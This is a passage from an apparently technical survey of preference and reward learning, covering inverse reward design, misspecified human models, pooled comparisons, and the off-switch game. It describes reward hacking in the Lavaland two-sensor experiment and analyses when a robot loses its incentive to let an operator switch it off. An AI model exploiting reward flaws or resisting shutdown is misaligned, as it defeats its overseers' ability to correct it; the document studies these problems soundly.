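|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Either of the two runs | That run |
| Demonstration | Any possible run | That run |
| Physical correction | Any push | The planned run, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switching off or doing nothing | Stopping where it is, or carrying on as planned |
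| Instruction | Any instruction in the vocabulary | A random run that obeys the instruction |
| Reward or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
| State of the room | Any state the room could be in | The past human behaviour that would have led to it |

The row on punishment reflects experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner relative to what they expected of it. The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. For example, if a carpet lies across the shortest way through a room and shows no wear, people have probably been walking around it, and the robot should too. A reward function written by a designer also fits the scheme, because the designer chose it from the reward functions they could have written.

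Considering what else a person could have said prevents some silly readings of an instruction. A robot that never moves obeys "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

If the signals are independent once the reward is fixed, a learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities, using a separate β for each kind of signal. Jeon and colleagues point out that a person's choice of which kind of signal to give is also informative. For example, if an operator hits the off switch rather than nudging the robot or speaking to it, that suggests nudging would not have been enough.

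The weak point is the choice set, which the learner usually has to guess. Suppose the operator takes the dirt path ten times, and the learner believes she could have crossed the lawn each time. With β = 1, the ten trips favor the hypothesis that dirt is better by 1 over the hypothesis that she has no preference by about 45 to 1. But if there was a fence around the lawn, the trips are no evidence of a preference. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that errors of this kind can be catastrophic.

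### Why simplicity does not settle it

All these models assume that people are at least roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a learner could infer without that assumption.

One model divides a person into a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the person's biases. The observed policy π satisfies p(R) = π. The model also assumes that the learner already knows π completely and can predict what the person would do in every state, so any difficulty in recovering R does not come from a lack of data.

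Any reward can explain any policy, because the planner might ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Some of the explanations are very easy to construct:

- *Indifferent:* the reward is zero everywhere, and the planner always produces π.
- *Fully rational:* the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
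- *Anti-rational:* the reward is −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Any other explanation also has an anti-rational counterpart, in which the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of the reward it is given. An operator who skilfully keeps off the grass may dislike grass, or she may love it and skilfully act against her own preference. Moving the walls of the maze, as Amin and Singh did, won't distinguish the two explanations, because she would act against her preference in the new maze as well.

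A learner also cannot protect itself by choosing a cautious policy. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that every policy has regret at least half the worst possible under some reward.

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual practice is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that writes out its planner and reward. Adding a short instruction that applies the planner to the reward turns any such program into a program for π, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But a few lines of code also turn a program for π into any of the three explanations above, so all three are close to that minimum. Reversing both the planner and the reward takes only a few more lines, so the true explanation and its reversed twin are about equally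 complex. These results are proven for programming languages that can express the basic operations briefly.

The last step is the conjecture that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much more complex than the simplest one. It would have to specify, for instance, how much seeing an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle questions on which people disagree. Cultures differ in how they explain the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument.

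If the conjecture is right, a preference for simplicity favours the wrong explanations. Otherwise, the true explanation may be among the simplest, but we still can't use simplicity to distinguish it from its twin.

### Assumptions that would settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may still be solvable. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and these judgements often agree, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, will suffice. Even a very modest one, "β is positive", determines which of A and B is more likely to be better.

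Asking people what they want still requires a model of how they produce signals, because speaking is also behaviour. A thoroughly self-defeating operator who likes grass would say that she hates it. The learner therefore has to assume that people mostly mean what they say. This seems safe to assume about the operator, though people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

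Another proposal treats biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited computing power in the environments where it evolved. This would give the learner an independent reason to expect some planners rather than others. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this approach extremely difficult in practice and object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

A learner can also start with a planner close to Boltzmann rationality and adjust it to fit the person. The starting planner is then the normative assumption. In 2019, Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to learn people's biases from data, but according to Skalse and Abate they ran into significant practical difficulties.

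The theorem shows that some assumption about people is unavoidable, but not that it has to be elaborate or exactly true.

### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate work out how far a learner's assumed model of behaviour can differ from the one the person actually follows before the error matters. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward that would produce the observed policy if its model were correct. The error is harmless if that reward always agrees with the intended objective about which actions are optimal or, by a stricter standard, about how all policies rank. The table gives the exact conditions.

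| What the learner assumes | When it still finds the optimal actions | When it still ranks all policies correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann rationality | The person takes every action sometimes, and in each state the optimal actions are the most likely | The person is Boltzmann-rational with a different β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | The person fits the model with a different α |
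| Perfect optimality | Never | Never |

Suppose an operator likes dirt best, then pavement, then grass, but chooses dirt 60% of the time, pavement 15% and grass 25%. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality will correctly rank dirt first, but it will rank grass above pavement.

The theorem about β assumes unlimited data and a positive β, so it is consistent with the example of A and B, where changing β changed the answer. Under the theorem's assumptions, a wrong β only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change the ranking. With only four choices, as in the example, a wrong β makes the learner too confident or not confident enough, and a wrong sign reverses the answer.

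Several other errors can be harmful however small they are:

- *Wrong dynamics.* If the learner is mistaken about the probabilities of the next states, the inferred reward can be wrong by about 0.5 or more on the scale from 0 to 1 described earlier.
- *Wrong discount factor.* The same is true here, provided that the agent's actions affect what happens next.
- *Slightly wrong behaviour.* If the policy that the learner sees differs a little from the one its model predicts, the error can come arbitrarily close to 1. This covers any small flaw in the model, and also the sampling error in estimating a policy from a limited number of drives.

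The first two results apply to all three models in the table. The first also applies to any other model whose predictions don't change under redistribution, and the second to any other model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping. The third applies to any model in which a small change in the reward causes only a small change in behaviour, such as Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

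A learner can infer the wrong objective if its model of the environment's dynamics is wrong. For example, an operator might avoid a bridge because it is often closed. If the learner's model treats the bridge as always open, the learner will infer that she dislikes bridges, and it will send the robot the long way round in a town where the bridges never close.

These are worst cases. As with the gamble, a limit on the size of rewards should reduce the damage from wrong dynamics. Skalse and Abate say that their proof of the third result shows a problem only for rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with many models from psychology. Wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. More realistic models therefore seem worth building, even though none will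 be exact.

### People who are still learning

The standard models treat a person's policy as fixed. A new operator may spend her first week on bad routes because she doesn't yet know the park, and a learner using such a model will infer that she likes those routes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer who sees the actions of a person who is still learning, but not her rewards.

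Their weaker assumption is that the person has *no regret*, which means that her average shortfall per step, compared with the best policy, tends to zero. If there is only one state, the observer can predict a reward of 1 for her latest action and 0 for every other action. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the observer acts on these predictions for T steps, its total shortfall is at most f(T) + 1, where f(T) is the person's own total shortfall. With several states, the observer remembers her latest action in each, and its total shortfall is at most f(T) plus the number of states.

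The observer cannot learn much beyond the best action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, for any prediction method, there is a no-regret person for whom the total error in the predicted reward grows in proportion to T. Their example is a person who always takes the first action. With two actions, the true reward could be (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). These are about 0.71 apart, so any prediction is off by at least 0.35 for one of them, however long the observer watches. The same holds if the observer predicts the person's Boltzmann probabilities instead.

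The person in this counterexample makes no mistakes, so the observer faces the same difficulty as with the expert at the three-way fork.

The second model is more informative. The person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of the reward, and her estimates improve fast enough that their average error tends to zero. The observer records how often she has taken each action and infers the reward that would produce those frequencies:

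Rₜ(a) = (1/β)(log pₜ(a) − average of log pₜ) + constant.

pₜ(a) is the share of her past choices that went to a, and the average runs over all the actions. If her own total error grows like √T, the observer's grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error also tends to zero. A similar guarantee covers tasks with several states, with more weight on the states she visits often.

Suppose a traveler chooses between two routes at random for 20 days, then takes the better one 88% of the time. With β = 1, the true difference in reward is about 2. After 40 days the observer estimates a difference of 0.8, because half the record comes from the period when the traveler knew nothing about the routes. After 1,000 days the estimate is 1.9.

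The guarantee requires the observer to know β, and it weakens if the person takes some actions very rarely. It also requires the sum of the rewards to be fixed in advance, because choices can't reveal a constant added to every reward. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that an observer of this second kind of person can also guarantee good predictions of her final choice probabilities or of her best action. They acknowledge that Boltzmann choice does not really capture the limits of human reasoning.

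### Comparisons pooled from different people

Developers often fit a single Bradley–Terry model to comparisons collected from many people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what this does. The paper uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the data, such as who made the comparison or which standard they were applying.

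Suppose a delivery company asks its customers whether they prefer parcels left on the doorstep or at a collection point. The doorstep is better by 1 for 60% of them. The other 40% live where thieves take parcels, and for them it is worse by 10. If everyone always picks the better option for them, the doorstep wins 60% of the comparisons, and the fitted model scores it higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. But on average the doorstep is worse by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4. No method could discover this from the comparisons alone, because people would make the same choices if the doorstep were worse by only 1 for the 40%.

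Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank options by *Borda count*, which is an option's average chance of beating the alternatives. The reason is that, when every pair appears equally often, the best-fitting scores u satisfy

Σ P(a beats b) = Σ 1/(1 + exp(u(b) − u(a)))

for each option a, where both sums run over the other options b. Options that win more often overall must therefore have higher scores.

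As a result, the ranking of two options can depend on which other options are in the data. Suppose the company adds a third option, leaving parcels with a neighbour. The 60% rank it last, and the 40% rank it between the collection point and the doorstep. The doorstep beats each alternative 60% of the time. The collection point beats the doorstep 40% of the time and the neighbour every time, for an average of 70%. The model now ranks the collection point first, although nobody's preference between it and the doorstep has changed.

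Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a distribution of scores for each option instead of a single number. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context may matter, and a cautious system can then rank options by the low end of their distributions. They tried this on comparisons of chatbot answers in which people had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no record of which standard applied. The cautious ranking made the model less likely to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal. Recording the standard would be better still, because a developer could then fit a separate score for each standard.

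## Treating a written reward as evidence: inverse reward design

A reward function that someone wrote is also evidence about the intended objective, and a learner needs an observation model for it. Alice wrote her reward for lawns and dirt paths, so it doesn't show how a robot should treat lava. But a robot that doubted every number in the reward equally would also hesitate to cross grass.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted the robot to doubt only the parts of the reward that Alice never needed to get right. Their method, *inverse reward design* (IRD), assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward that produces better behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the intended objective.

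### The likelihood and the posterior

Let w̃ be the weights that the designer wrote, w a candidate for the weights she intended, and M̃ the training environment. A robot that optimizes w̃ in M̃ produces certain feature totals, such as six steps and no grass cells. Call these φ̃, or their average if the robot's behaviour is partly random. By the candidate objective, this behaviour is worth w·φ̃. The likelihood is then

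P(w̃ | w, M̃) = exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w).

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with a choice set made up of all the rewards the designer could have written. β measures how good she is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) exp(βw·φ̃) / Z(w),

and the normalizing constant is

Z(w) = ∫ exp(βw·φ(v)) dv,

where v runs over every proxy she could have written and φ(v) is the feature totals that v would have produced in training.

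The learner can't leave out Z(w), because it differs between candidates. Without it, a candidate that awards 100 extra points to every route would seem an excellent explanation of whatever the designer wrote. Dividing by Z(w) cancels the extra points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

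Z(w) is very hard to compute because it covers every possible proxy, and for each one the learner has to solve a planning problem to work out how the robot would have behaved. With 50 weights and only two possible values for each, there would be about 10¹⁵ planning problems.

### A worked example

We can work through a small case by hand. In training, a robot can reach its target over the grass in 4 steps, 2 of them on grass cells, or along the dirt in 6 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1. The designer's intended value for a grass cell is either −2 or 0, with equal prior probability. Her intended value for a lava cell is −10 with prior probability 0.2 and otherwise 0. The designer writes −2 for grass and 0 for lava. We set β = 1 and assume that the robot always takes the best route under the reward it is given.

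| Intended value of grass | Return of the dirt route | Return of the grass route |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −6 | −8 |
| 0 | −6 | −4 |

Writing −2 for grass sends the robot along the dirt, and writing 0 sends it over the grass. If the designer intends −2, the chance that she writes −2 is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88.

If she intends 0, the chance that she writes −2 is

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) = 0.12.

The two values for grass were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that grass is worth −2 rises from 0.5 to 0.88. This change comes entirely from the normalizing constant. The numerator of both fractions is e⁻⁶, because the dirt route contains no grass and is worth the same either way.

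The probability that lava is worth −10 stays at 0.2 because there was no lava in training, so the number she wrote for it made no difference to the robot's behaviour. With a better designer (β = 3), the probability for grass rises to 0.998, but the probability for lava is still 0.2.

It would also stay at 0.2 if she had written −10 for lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues intend this, since they want the robot to treat rewards that lead to similar behaviour in training as equally likely, whichever of them the designer wrote. But it seems wrong here, because someone who writes −10 for lava is probably giving a warning, and the warning has no effect on the result. The obvious repair is to assume she had lava in mind and include some in M̃.

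The posterior also implies only that lava's value is unknown, not that lava is dangerous. On average a lava cell is worth 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so a robot that plans with the average would cross one to save three steps. Dylan Hadfield-Menell made the same point in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021), saying that for all the robot can tell, the new terrain might be a magic carpet that carries it straight to the gold. The experiments therefore combined the inference with a cautious planner, which scores each cell by the worst of several plausible rewards.

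### Two ways to approximate the constant

One approximation replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies v₁, …, v_N:

Ẑ(w) = exp(βw·φ(w)) + Σ exp(βw·φ(vᵢ)).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate w itself, which is the first term. (Their printed formula has no exponential there, apparently by mistake.) Including w presumably helps because a designer who intends w could have written w. If the sample contains only bad proxies, leaving out w makes Z(w) too small, so w looks too probable.

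The other approximation sums over the routes through the training environment, and not over the rewards that could have led to them:

Z(w) ≈ (∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

The posterior is then the same one that maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning would give after β demonstrations with average features φ̃. The robot works out what it would do in training under the written reward, treats this behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times, and infers her objective from these imagined demonstrations. A higher β means more demonstrations and therefore more confidence.

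In the worked example, β = 1 amounts to a single imagined drive along the dirt, and the approximation gives 0.88, the same as the exact calculation. If the designer could also have written −3 for grass, two of her three options would lead to the dirt route, so picking one of them would be weaker evidence. The exact probability would fall to 0.81, but the approximation would still give 0.88 because there are still only two routes. The learner therefore doesn't have to guess what else the designer might have written, which could be an advantage in practice, but the approximation is no longer quite a model of someone writing a reward.

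### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a collection of random grid maps on which a robot has to reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used one of the two approximations, and measured the share of runs that touched lava.

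In two simple conditions, the robot had ready-made features for the terrain:

- *Side effects.* One feature indicated lava. Since the training maps had none, every weight on this feature fitted the evidence equally well.
- *Two sensors.* Each of two sensors reported whether a cell was grass, dirt or target, and in training they always agreed. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.

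The two-sensor condition models *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward, as the boat did when it circled for points. A robot that takes its proxy reward literally heads for the lava if the proxy relies on the sensor that misreads lava as the target. The written reward can't show which sensor the designer would have trusted if the two had disagreed. A robot that accounts for this uncertainty and plans cautiously heads for the target on which both sensors agree.

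In the two harder conditions, the robot saw no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer valued the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, and forgot about lava. In the raw-observation version, the researchers fitted a linear function of the 50 numbers to these values, using 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the classifier version, a classifier sorted each cell into one of the three types, and the proxy assigned the value for that type.

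The paper reports the results in a bar chart and doesn't state the rates in the text. The IRD robots touched lava less often than the literal robot in both simple conditions. They did about as well with raw observations, even though nothing in the data marked a cell as lava. All the methods did much worse with the classifier. The chart's scale runs to 0.8 for the harder pair of conditions and 0.4 for the simple pair.

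The classifier has to give lava one of its existing labels, and a single lava cell labelled as the target can be enough to lead the robot into the lava. If the classifier labels one lava cell in five as the target, a map with five lava cells has a 67% chance of containing at least one false target. The IRD robots also had to infer a linear reward on the 50 numbers that would reproduce the training behaviour, which came from terrain the classifier had already sorted, and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

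The results are encouraging, but the problem was very small. No person wrote the proxies. The researchers picked them at random in the simple conditions and used fixed values in the others. A conference reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues liked the idea but wanted to see it used on a real task with a reward obtained from a human.

The experiments compared IRD only with a robot that took the proxy literally, so they don't show whether IRD does better than a simple rule such as "avoid anything unlike the training maps". The two should behave differently if, for example, a training map had a flower bed in a far corner. The simple rule would treat flowers as familiar, but IRD would leave the penalty for crossing them uncertain, because no sensible route went near them and the designer had no reason to get that number right. Both would keep the robot away from unfamiliar things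 that are good, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give as an example.

### Writing one reward for each environment

Designers usually test a reward in several environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one often spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment. The rewards may disagree, because each is only evidence about a common objective. If the designer writes w̃₁, …, w̃_N for environments M̃₁, …, M̃_N,

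P(w | all the proxies) ∝ P(w) Π P(w̃ᵢ | w, M̃ᵢ).

Continuing the example, suppose the designer also considers a map with no grass, where the robot can take a 4-step path that includes one lava cell or go around the lava in 6 steps. She writes −10 for lava, and the robot goes around. She is almost certain to write this if lava is worth −10, and has a 0.12 chance of writing it if lava is worth 0. Her choice therefore raises the probability that lava is worth −10 from 0.2 to 0.68. The probability for grass remains 0.88, and she never had to consider grass and lava together.

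Ratner and colleagues tested this on people recruited online, who adjusted the weights with sliders. In one study, 30 people wrote rewards for five grid maps. In another, 60 people wrote rewards for a seven-joint robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Everyone tried both methods, writing one reward for all the environments together and a separate reward for each.

Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time on average. People rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use, and the resulting rewards had 69.8% less regret in unseen environments. The robot planned with the average of the posterior, so the improvement didn't depend on a cautious planner.

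Ratner and colleagues also applied IRD to the single rewards to check whether the improvement came from the inference rather than from splitting up the task. This reduced regret in the grid study, but the separate rewards still did significantly better in both studies.

In further experiments on grid maps, separate rewards helped most when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types on a map, the trade-off is easy with either method. With all five on every map, people have to set every weight each time, so splitting up the task saves no effort. The time saved was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though separate rewards still led to lower regret and were easier to use.

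People took longer on maps where few rewards produced the right route, but those maps led to lower regret. We would expect this from ambiguity sets, since a reward that is hard to find has few alternatives that would have done equally well.

Participants in the studies saw the route they were supposed to produce, which came from a hidden reward, and only had to find weights that reproduced it. This made their task easier than that of a real designer, who also has to decide what good behaviour would look like.

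### What the method takes for granted

*Rewards are linear, and the prior includes the right one.* If a robot observes only the brightness of each cell, and lava is exactly halfway between dirt and grass in brightness, any linear reward must also place lava halfway between them in value. A robot that has learned that dirt is worth 0 and grass −2 will be sure that lava is worth −1, although it has never encountered any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a similar warning about describing terrain by its colour. The inference itself doesn't need linear rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes only that the learner has a prior over the possible rewards and can approximately compute a posterior. But evidence can't help if the prior excludes every reward close to the intended objective.

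Even when the prior includes the right reward, the robot's behavior depends heavily on the probabilities in that prior. In the worked example, the 0.2 for lava came entirely from the prior, and with a prior of zero the robot would have gone straight across the lava. The researchers gave their robots a normal distribution, under which unfamiliar terrain is no more likely to be terrible than wonderful. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that this was laziness, and that a better prior would allow for rare but catastrophic failures. Someone would still have to decide how likely those failures are.

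*The formula assumes that the designer's errors are independent.* Suppose she considers a second map with lava and copies the −10 from the first without checking it. The formula counts the copy as new evidence and raises the probability that lava is worth −10 from 0.68 to 0.95. A misconception that she carries from map to map has the same effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and suggest models with systematic bias as future work. Ratner and colleagues also call independence a simplifying assumption.

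*The robot knows the training environment.* Developers often have a record of where they tested a system. In his interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell imagines a company that fills a warehouse with mock living rooms and has engineers adjust a household robot's reward until it behaves well in all of them. The robot could have an exact description of those rooms. He also suggests a looser reading, in which M̃ is whatever the designer was picturing when she wrote the reward. This would explain the deliberate −10 for lava, but the robot would have to guess what she was picturing.

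A wrong guess can be worse than not using the method at all. Suppose the robot assumes that she had checked the map with the lava shortcut, when she never saw it and hadn't thought about lava. If lava were worth −10, a designer who had checked that map would almost never have written 0 for it, so the robot takes her 0 as strong evidence that lava is harmless. The probability that lava is worth −10 falls from 0.2 to about 0.0001.

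Both approximations require the robot to solve planning problems repeatedly during inference, which is quick on a small grid but slow almost anywhere else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed using planners that give approximate answers or learn from experience to plan quickly, but did not test them. In 2021 Hadfield-Menell still thought that the available methods of Bayesian inference could not track the right kinds of uncertainty for much more advanced systems, though he expected the approach to benefit ordinary ones.

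Filan raised a different objection, which would apply even if all these assumptions held. He finds a text editor that does exactly what he types easier to predict than a search engine that guesses what he meant, and predictability seems valuable in a powerful system. Hadfield-Menell replied that a text editor can do much less. He thinks that in the complex settings where people use AI, a predictable system is often predictably bad. That seems right in the lava example, because a designer can easily foresee what a robot that follows the reward literally will do only if she has already thought of lava. But to debug an IRD robot, she needs to understand its prior and its model of the training environment as well as the reward she wrote.

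### Rewards written by language models

Language models now write reward functions too, and IRD might be used to interpret them, but no work published since 2025 appears to do this. It is less clear whether anyone has applied IRD in that time to reward models learned from data.

Recent work on rewards from language models mostly has a different aim. *RF-Agent* (2026) seeks a reward that trains a high-performing controller efficiently. It organizes a language model's successive attempts at a reward function as a tree, so that lessons from one branch can improve the rewards on another. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), which concerns teams of cooperating agents, cites the 2017 IRD paper. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is closer to IRD, because it treats the true reward as an unknown random variable and the proxy as an approximation of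 it. But it assumes that, once the true reward is fixed, the proxy is independent of the environment, whereas in IRD the proxy is informative because of the environment the designer had in mind.

An automated search might suit IRD in one respect, because it tries many rewards in a known simulator. The training environment is therefore on record, and the final reward has probably been tuned to it more thoroughly than an engineer could manage. But the search tunes the reward to a measure of success that somebody wrote down. If that measure leaves out lava, a better search will make an IRD robot more confident about everything the measure includes, without giving it any information about lava.

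## Acting and asking while the objective is uncertain

A robot that has assigned probabilities to several objectives still has to choose what to do. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that it assigns probability 0.2 to a lava cell being worth −10 and 0.8 to it being worth 0. Each step subtracts 1 from the total reward. The robot can reach its target in 4 steps by crossing one lava cell, or in 8 steps by going around.

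| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth 0 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | −4 | −6 | −14 |
| Around it | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A planner that maximizes the average crosses the lava. One that maximizes the worst case goes around.

### What the average leaves out

For a route ξ with feature totals φ(ξ) and uncertain weights w,

E[w·φ(ξ)] = E[w]·φ(ξ).

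The right-hand side contains only the average weights, so a robot that is unsure about lava takes the same route as one that is certain lava is worth −2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning this way ignores the uncertainty that inverse reward design computes.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) notes that this equivalence assumes the robot cannot learn any more about the reward. Suppose it can ask the designer about lava before setting off, and she answers truthfully. If lava is harmful, the robot goes around for a reward of −8, and if not, it crosses for −4. Its expected reward is 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−4) = −4.8. Without the answer it was −6, so the answer raises the expected reward by 1.2, and the robot should ask if asking lowers the reward by less than that. A robot certain that lava is worth −2 would have no reason to ask.

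An answer would help the worst-case planner even more, raising its average result from −8 to −4.8. But the planner considers only the worst outcome, which is −8 whether or not it asks, so it would not give up anything to get the answer.

Caution can also lower the average reward. Suppose the unknown terrain is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. Crossing it now averages −4 + 9 − 1 = +4, but the worst case is still −14, so the cautious planner goes around and gives up 12 points on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be the key to using the posterior well.

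### Worst compared with what?

Behaviour cannot reveal a constant added to every route's reward. Such a constant doesn't affect which route a planner chooses if it maximises the average reward across candidates, because every route's average changes by the same amount. It can affect a worst-case planner's choice, because that planner compares candidate rewards with one another, and each candidate could have a different constant.

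In the lava example, suppose we measure each route relative to the shortcut. Crossing is then worth 0 under both candidates, and going around is worth +6 if lava is harmful and −4 if it isn't. The worst case is 0 for crossing and −4 for going around, so the cautious planner now crosses the lava, even though only the zero point has changed.

Someone therefore has to choose a reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

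- *The starting state*, which gets the same value under every candidate. When the estimates vary widely, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- *The average features of the training behaviour.* When in doubt, the robot tries to behave as it would have in training.
- *The other possible routes.* The planner subtracts log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ from each candidate's score, and so favours routes that compare well with the alternatives under every candidate.

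The training behaviour worked best in a preliminary comparison on Lavaland. The researchers think this is because the test maps usually still had a route like those in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

They also compared two ways of taking the minimum:

- per route: maximize min over w of w·φ(ξ)
- per step: maximize Σₜ min over w of w·φ(sₜ)

Suppose either moss or flowers are worth −10 per cell, but not both, and a route crosses one cell of each. The route loses 10 points under either candidate objective, but the per-step rule counts a loss of 20 because it can use a different candidate for each cell. The rule therefore guards against an objective in which both are worth −10, which the robot has already ruled out.

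Even so, the per-step rule was substantially more robust. The researchers suspect this is because the robot works with a limited sample of candidates. If moss and flowers might both be harmful, the per-step rule needs one candidate in the sample that penalizes moss and another that penalizes flowers, while the per-route rule needs a single candidate that penalizes both.

### Choosing what to ask

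An objective may have dozens of uncertain weights, and the designer has limited time. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, the robot asks her to choose from a small set of reward functions and treats her choice as evidence about the intended objective, using the same likelihood as before.

In the researchers' example, an assistant books flights for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the best flight in training, a $7 nonstop. The assistant never wrongly picks an overnight flight during this process, so she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalize them. To find out whether she minds flying overnight, the assistant can ask her to choose between two rewards that both ignore stops. One would select a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes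 flying overnight. A designer who only wrote down her best reward would never have compared these two flights, because both are worse than the $7 one.

To choose a question, the robot maximizes the expected information gain,

H[answer] − E[H[answer | true reward]].

H is entropy, which measures unpredictability in bits. The second term subtracts the unpredictability that would remain even if the robot knew the objective. A truthful answer about the lava provides 0.72 bits. If Alice would answer a question by tossing a coin, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

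A question's information gain can differ from its value. For example, a question about terrain the robot will never encounter can provide a full bit without improving any route. But if nobody knows where the robot will go, learning as much as possible about the objective seems a sensible aim.

Evaluating every set of five rewards from a pool of 100 would take about 75 million calculations. The robot instead builds the set one reward at a time, which takes about 500 calculations, and in the experiments this worked as well as searching 10,000 random sets. In another format, the robot fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set one or a few, perhaps with sliders.

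The researchers tested the method on choices among 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. After as few as five questions, even randomly chosen small sets led to lower regret than letting the designer choose from all the rewards at once. Large sets were better at first because they quickly identify the best behaviour in training. After that, the robot needs comparisons between inferior options. Choosing the sets actively, rather than at random, reduced regret substantially further.

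The robot could also infer a reward with hundreds of interactions between features by asking only about linear rewards. When it wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear too, it became confident but still had high regret.

A simulated designer answered all the questions, using exactly the formula and the β that the robot assumed. Like ordinary inverse reward design, the method can't learn about a feature that is missing from the training environment. The researchers suggest choosing the environments actively too, much as Amin and Singh moved the walls of their maze.

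### Letting a person interrupt

A person can also inform a robot by stopping it. In the off-switch game, the robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. Let U be how much better the action is for the person than switching off. If she stops the robot exactly when U is negative, waiting beats the robot's next best option by

Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] P(U < 0)}.

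Suppose an operator can stop our robot at the fork and send it around the lava. Compared with going around, crossing is worth +4 with probability 0.8 and −6 with probability 0.2. Δ is the smaller of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 and 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. It is therefore 1.2, the same as the value of the question, so the robot has as much reason to leave the switch alone as it had to ask.

This incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain, and it can disappear if the operator makes mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 3.2(1 − e) − 1.2e, while crossing immediately is worth 2, so the robot should wait only if e is below about 27%. If the probability that lava is harmful falls to 1%, the limit falls to about 1.5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different model, in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, but they find the same trade-off. They give the example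 of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler turn it off.

### People who choose actions to teach

*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL) treats the interaction between a person and a robot as a game, also called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where s is the state, aᴴ is the person's action, aᴿ is the robot's, and θ is the person's goal. The person knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes their expected total reward. The person may therefore do better by choosing an action that reveals her goal, even if she would act differently alone.

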